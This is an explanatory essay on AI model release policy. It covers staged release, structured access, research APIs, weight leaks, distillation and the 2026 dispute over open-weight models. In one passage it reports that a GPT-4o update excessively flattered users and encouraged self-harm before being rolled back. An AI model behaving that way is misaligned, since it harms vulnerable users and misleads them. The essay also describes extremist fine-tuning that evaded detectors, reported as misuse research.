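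The leading companies now treat even summary facts about their research as sensitive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve and said that laboratories rarely share such data.

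OpenAI's figures suggest that a lot of research has happened out of public view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research took effect at once in a model from around March 2026, and the company then caught up on compute. Even if this is right, part of the jump comes from research that outsiders can't look up.

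In the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Unpublished methods probably matter more to competition between laboratories than any one set of weights, though withholding the weights still stops a person who has no chips until an equivalent model appears. It is hard to judge from public scores how far ahead secret methods have put the leading laboratories. Raschka cautions that the closed laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

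## Staged release and structured access

Withholding the weights may hold rivals back for only a few months, and during that time everyone else can read the research but can't run the model. Seger and colleagues recommend two ways to use that time better, staged release and structured access. Structured access lets people use the model through an interface the developer controls, without receiving a copy. A developer can combine either approach with published research. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 while releasing the model in stages, and a paper on GPT-3 while selling access through an API.

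In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing successively larger versions of a model, weights included. More recent writers usually use it to mean widening access to a single model, for example from a few testers to API customers and then to anyone who wants to download it. Widening access lets developers test the actual model instead of relying on limited evidence from a smaller one.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

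*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages. OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November. It delayed the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

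Four universities and institutes studied the larger models in the meantime, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell had GPT-2 complete a New York Times article from its opening and picked out the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real articles. A follow-up without the hand-picking found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Withholding the largest version after OpenAI published the 774-million one in August therefore gave readers little extra protection.

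A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The models produced text that fitted each ideology, and fine-tuning made this text much harder for an existing detector to spot. A simple OpenAI detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 74% for the largest model, where guessing would score 50%. A later detector reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI had also published sample outputs from all four model sizes in May, so outsiders could start building detectors for models they couldn't yet download.

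OpenAI's team also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. The team found a few explicit plans and no direct misuse in public forums. It couldn't rule out misuse by states, which is much harder to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

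Solaiman and colleagues give this lack of misuse as one reason for the full release in November. They also cite useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and what they had learned from their partners. Withholding the model no longer achieved much. Two students had already published a replica, OpenGPT-2, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had made another but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. OpenAI had struggled to find out how far such efforts had got, because laboratories tend to keep unpublished work private.

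It is hard to tell whether the nine-month staged release prevented any harm or the fears were exaggerated, since activity on the forums would look much the same either way. The detectors and the credibility studies are clearer gains. Shevlane criticises staged release itself because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at harmful tasks. OpenAI also had no control over what people did with a version once they had downloaded it.

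### Widening access to one model

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers use staged release as a test before opening up a model. The developer offers successively larger versions through an API, watches how people use and misuse each one, and fixes problems before releasing the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards, Seger and colleagues take that as a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, since anyone with a copy could easily get around the safeguards.

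Staged release has two drawbacks. People who would benefit from the model have to wait, and a competitor that skips the stages can take the developer's customers. Regulation could solve the competition problem by requiring the whole industry to stage its releases, but people would still have to wait.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat staging as gradually widening access to one model. They give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because its weights are already public and it has more than three million downloads a month.

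A developer can let people fine-tune the model on its servers as a trial for open release. Casper and colleagues also note that the developer will typically not want to restrict the data they use, because it needs to see what people would do with a downloaded copy. A useful trial therefore has to allow some of the misuse the developer is worried about, though the developer can at least shut the service down.

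Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes this approach company policy. The American developer published it on 31 July, after releasing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The paper proposes steps such as monitored API access, fine-tuning on the company's own servers and early access for vetted defenders, with wider access only when the evidence supports it. For the Inkling models, the company ran its own safety tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the models to bring out their most dangerous abilities. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is the marginal-risk reasoning that Bengio and colleagues caution about.

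Thinking Machines Lab adds that the stages have to move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. A nine-month programme like GPT-2's would be longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights twelve days later, on 4 November. That may be enough time to catch a glaring fault, but not to run studies like the ones at Cornell and Middlebury.

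### Lending the model

Shevlane bases structured access on the idea that a model is both information and a tool. As information, it is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. As a tool, it is something they can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard gives someone access to only certain rooms in a building. This avoids the "no sweet spot" problem with selective disclosure.

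Use controls, one of the two groups into which Shevlane divides the necessary controls, determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build some of them into the software. Google's Vision service, for example, recognises the faces of only a particular set of celebrities. Others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but it could also turn away customers who plan to use the model that way. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords; forbidden ones, such as spam; and ones it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor requests and block accounts.

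Controls on modification and reproduction keep people from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own. The basic measures are to keep the weights and training code private and to secure the servers. A developer can also limit the number of requests and offer fine-tuning on its own machines, where it can vet customers' proposed changes.

These reproduction controls conflict with a release that withholds the weights but shares most other materials. Shevlane wants developers to withhold the training code because anyone who can rerun the training can also leave out the safety measures. If a developer publishes its code and data, others can build the model themselves and avoid the restrictions on its API. Shevlane would still let developers share information that has high social value and is of little use for rebuilding the model, which probably includes evaluation results.

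Developers can also release a locked copy of a model, or only part of it. Shevlane discusses encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, but calls control over software on other people's computers an "uphill struggle". Casper and colleagues consider splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant messages between device and server slow the model down. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is another option. In practice it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

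### What researchers need

An ordinary API is designed for customers, and researchers often need more. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access they use. They distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of access | What a researcher can do with it | Work that relies on it |
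|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect the answers, sometimes with the probability of each possible next token | Most current tests of abilities and safety |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples or rewards | Research on making models follow people's intentions; tests for hidden abilities |
| Inspecting | See the weights and the calculations behind an answer | Interpretability |
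| Modifying | Change the weights or calculations and observe the effect | Interpretability |
| Background information | Study the training data, training method, earlier snapshots and related models | Explaining why a model behaves as it does |

Some researchers dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access. Others could run their experiments but couldn't explain the results, because they didn't know how the developer had trained the model. Published research can supply much of that information without the weights, so an API and a detailed paper are more useful together than either alone.

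Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs" for trusted researchers. Researchers could see which model they are using, how the developer trained it and the probabilities it assigns to tokens. They could also fine-tune models, study families of related models and use old versions to repeat earlier experiments. Interpretability research is harder to support through an API. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests that researchers could send their analysis code to the developer and get back only the results, as some researchers do with private health data.

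With a gated download, approved researchers get the weights, so they can inspect and change anything. But they need their own hardware to run the model, and Seger and colleagues note that safety researchers outside the companies sometimes lack it. An API removes this need by running the model on the developer's computers. Seger and colleagues want developers to vet and keep records of everyone who receives the weights and, where possible, to put a unique fingerprint in each copy. Such arrangements take work, and OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each of its GPT-2 partners. Solaiman and colleagues warned that every additional partner made a premature release more likely.

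### Leaks and imitation

Weights shared only with researchers have leaked within weeks. In August 2022 Stability AI gave researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, which leaked before the public release later that month. The leak mattered less because the company already planned to publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA under a non-commercial research licence, approving applicants case by case, and the weights were on the public internet about a week later. LLaMA was therefore a gated download, although Seger and colleagues treated it as a release without weights. Withholding the weights is safer because no outsider has a copy to leak, though someone could still steal one from the developer.

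Seger and colleagues expect leaks to be frequent, because even a large model usually fits in a file of less than 256 gigabytes that people can share without leaving a trace. Anyone who has the published code can use the leaked weights immediately.

Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights never leave the original developer's servers. They can collect many of the model's answers and use them to train a new model with its own weights, a technique called distillation. Limits on the number of requests make this harder, but a company that sells answers can't set those limits very low.

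In July 2026, a wider dispute over open weights came to include how much distillation helps rivals. Anthropic argued that industrial-scale distillation lets competitors reproduce a leading model's abilities with far less compute, according to 李 (2026), in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT168. If so, a developer that withholds the weights but sells access weakens its main protection, the cost of training.

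Many other companies were wary of where this argument might lead. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta and many others also signed, described distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models and asked lawmakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. It acknowledged that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a real concern, but called for targeted legal and commercial remedies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how broadly the law should restrict copying through an API.

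### Who decides on access

Under structured access, the developer decides who may use the model and for what. Shevlane recognises the objection that this concentrates power in companies, which may have a commercial interest in these decisions and may not be accountable to anyone for them.

Part of Shevlane's reply is that outside bodies can set the rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane also doubts that handing out copies of a model distributes power. Anyone who downloads a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. The people who gain most may be those who already have power. For example, an employee can't start using AI surveillance software on their boss, even if the software is freely available.

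This is a good argument against treating downloads as a form of democracy. It is less convincing as a defence of structured access as companies practise it, because it works only if outside rules are already in place. It also gives little weight to the freedom itself, which matters a great deal to a small firm that would otherwise depend on one supplier's prices and terms.

Seger and colleagues worry that developers who receive too many requests for research access may favour people they know or expect to support their interests. Even a careful academic may study only the questions that the company's permissions allow. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several groups could decide who gets access and how much, and mention the UK's then-new Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

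The dispute of July 2026 was largely about this concentration of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed laboratories stood to benefit from such scrutiny. In the open letter published two days later, the signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI and Google signed after their absence drew attention, but Anthropic did not.

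Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to roll out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), the company instead wanted advanced chips kept from authoritarian governments, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

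In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, as does Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models. The proposed tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, so they are harder to dismiss as self-serving than the measures against distillation.

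In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outsiders much deeper access. In October, Anthropic let six people from the evaluation organisation METR work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but can't block the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays.

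These evaluators can learn things that no API would reveal, but the companies still decide whom to admit and on what terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that the field agree on common tiers of access, which would at least make these arrangements easier to compare. Outside readers also see less than the evaluators do. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment.
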